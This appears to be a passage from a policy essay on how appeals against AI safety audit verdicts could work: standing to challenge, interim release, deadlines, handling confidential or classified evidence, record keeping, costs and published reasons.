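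People a model may harm can help to narrow that list. They may notice a danger before the auditor does, but they rarely have the evidence to prove that the audit was wrong. The July bill would let the public report serious safety incidents in confidence. The regulator would have to review reports from developers, but could ignore those from the public. A stronger rule would require a reasoned answer within a fixed time if someone submitted specific new evidence, such as a failure that others could reproduce. An organisation could submit evidence for people who lack the money or technical skill to do it themselves.

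Other auditors have the skill to challenge a verdict, but their motives are mixed. A rival auditor may challenge a pass to discredit a competitor, or a refusal to win the developer's business. It should disclose its clients and supply a test that a neutral laboratory can repeat. If the laboratory gets the same result, the rival's motives matter much less.

Employees of the developer or the auditor may know more than any of these people. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers to detect information that a developer has withheld from an audit. Employees could use the same channels to alert a regulator to a false pass without publicly opposing their employer.

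### While the appeal is pending

A refusal means very little if the model can go on sale as soon as its developer appeals. For a new frontier model, the refusal should normally stay in force during the appeal, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let others run it. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall every copy. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't undo harm that users have already done.

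A limited release can reduce the harm caused by waiting. While considering a case, an appeal tribunal could let the developer supply the model to a small group of trusted partners, as OpenAI initially did with GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress. The tribunal could also ban only the disputed use, as the July bill would let the Secretary do in an emergency order.

A challenged pass should normally stand too, or a competitor could halt a product just by filing an appeal. But the regulator should be able to suspend the pass briefly if there is credible evidence of serious harm.

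A refusal should cover minor variants of the model. Otherwise a developer could change the model slightly, rename it and release it. The July bill's emergency orders would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless an order said otherwise. With an ordinary refusal, the developer should be able to get a variant exempted by showing that it has fixed the problem.

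### How long should an appeal take?

Under the July bill, a developer that used its full ten days to request a hearing could wait 40 days for a decision. Until then, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If a model stays competitive for about six months, 40 days is more than a fifth of its commercial life.

Simple errors need a faster route. Two people could re-score 100 answers within a few days, so a week is a reasonable limit. A tribunal that may need a new test could have 30 days, and decide early what should happen to the model in the meantime. The time limit should pause if the developer is slow to supply evidence.

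Deadlines also need a rule for what happens if the decision-maker misses one. Under the July bill, a provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest unless the Secretary has issued a final one, which gives the department good reason to act quickly. But a deadline can benefit a developer when the regulator is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which developers could release a model if the US government's testing centre did not finish evaluating it in time. The strength of the requirement would depend on the centre's capacity to keep up with every new model.

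If a tribunal is late in deciding an appeal against a refusal, the developer could be allowed a limited release instead of a full one. This would give the developer some relief without automatically putting a dangerous model on the open market when the tribunal is understaffed.

Some appeals will finish after the developer has replaced the model, but they are still worth deciding if the auditor plans to use the same test on the next one. In other cases, the verdict may be out of date before the appeal ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, while Article 44 of the EU AI Act allows certificates to last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. An appeal body should first check that the disputed certificate still describes the model people are using.

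### Evidence that one side cannot see

An appeal may involve the developer's trade secrets, the auditor's hidden test questions and a government's classified information. Keeping all of this from the other side would make a proper challenge almost impossible, but full disclosure could help competitors, let the developer train its model on the test questions or teach someone how to build a weapon.

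The July bill's hearing procedure would give the developer everything the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified material or secret tests. This is unusually generous to the developer, and it might tempt the Secretary to leave the best evidence out of the case to avoid revealing it.

Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean teams" used in company mergers, which may see confidential information but take no part in business decisions that the information could influence. In many appeals, a developer's lawyers and a few outside experts could examine the hidden tasks in the same way, as long as none of them trained models. For classified evidence, a government could use a lawyer with security clearance, like the special advocates in some British immigration and terrorism cases. The advocate can see the secret evidence and argue against it but generally can't discuss it with the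 client, who may be the only person able to explain it. The client should therefore receive at least a summary detailed enough to answer.

A member of the public who challenges a pass has the opposite problem, because the developer holds the secrets. The tribunal could appoint its own expert to check the disputed point and publish the finding. An attacker who read that a claimed safeguard failed in 12 of 50 attempts would not learn from that how to defeat it.

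Someone must also check whether the secrecy is necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration or, once one exists, to a standard-setting body. Under the July bill, the regulator would have 30 days to review a disputed redaction in a published audit and could read the full version in private. Only government officials could request a review, so the British MPs who wanted to see the missing evidence about Anthropic would have had no right to request one.

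An appeal can work only if the evidence still exists. Illinois requires developers to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy the model plus five years, according to DLA Piper (2026). The July bill would also require both the developer and the auditor to keep the supporting materials, but only for five years after the assessment. Re-scoring requires the original logs, and a fair retest requires the exact version of the model. Developers and auditors should keep all of these at least until the deadline for an appeal has passed.

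### Costs and published reasons

A high fee for retests would exclude small companies and groups of users but would not deter large developers. If approval is worth $100 million to a developer and a new test costs $500,000, even an 18% chance of passing is worth $18 million. A large developer would therefore keep paying for new tests, so the limit on retests matters more than the price.

The auditor should pay to correct its own scoring errors. A developer could pay for a retest in advance and get the money back if its appeal succeeded. If a member of the public produces strong enough evidence to justify a review, the regulator should pay for the rest of the work. Making challengers pay the developer's costs when they lose would discourage almost everyone except competitors from appealing.

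The tribunal should publish its reasons even when it upholds the verdict. Under the July bill, the Secretary would publish redacted versions of final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift them. But the Secretary would send a refusal to lift an order only to the developer, so outsiders could not learn why the developer's argument had failed or compare it with a successful one.

The published decision on the model that first scored 54 should include the original and corrected scores, the uncertainty, any retest result and the rule used to decide the case. It should also identify whether the mistake came from the scorer, the tasks or the auditor's judgment. Other developers could then check whether the same fault had affected their own models, and the accreditor could check whether the auditor had made the same mistake before.
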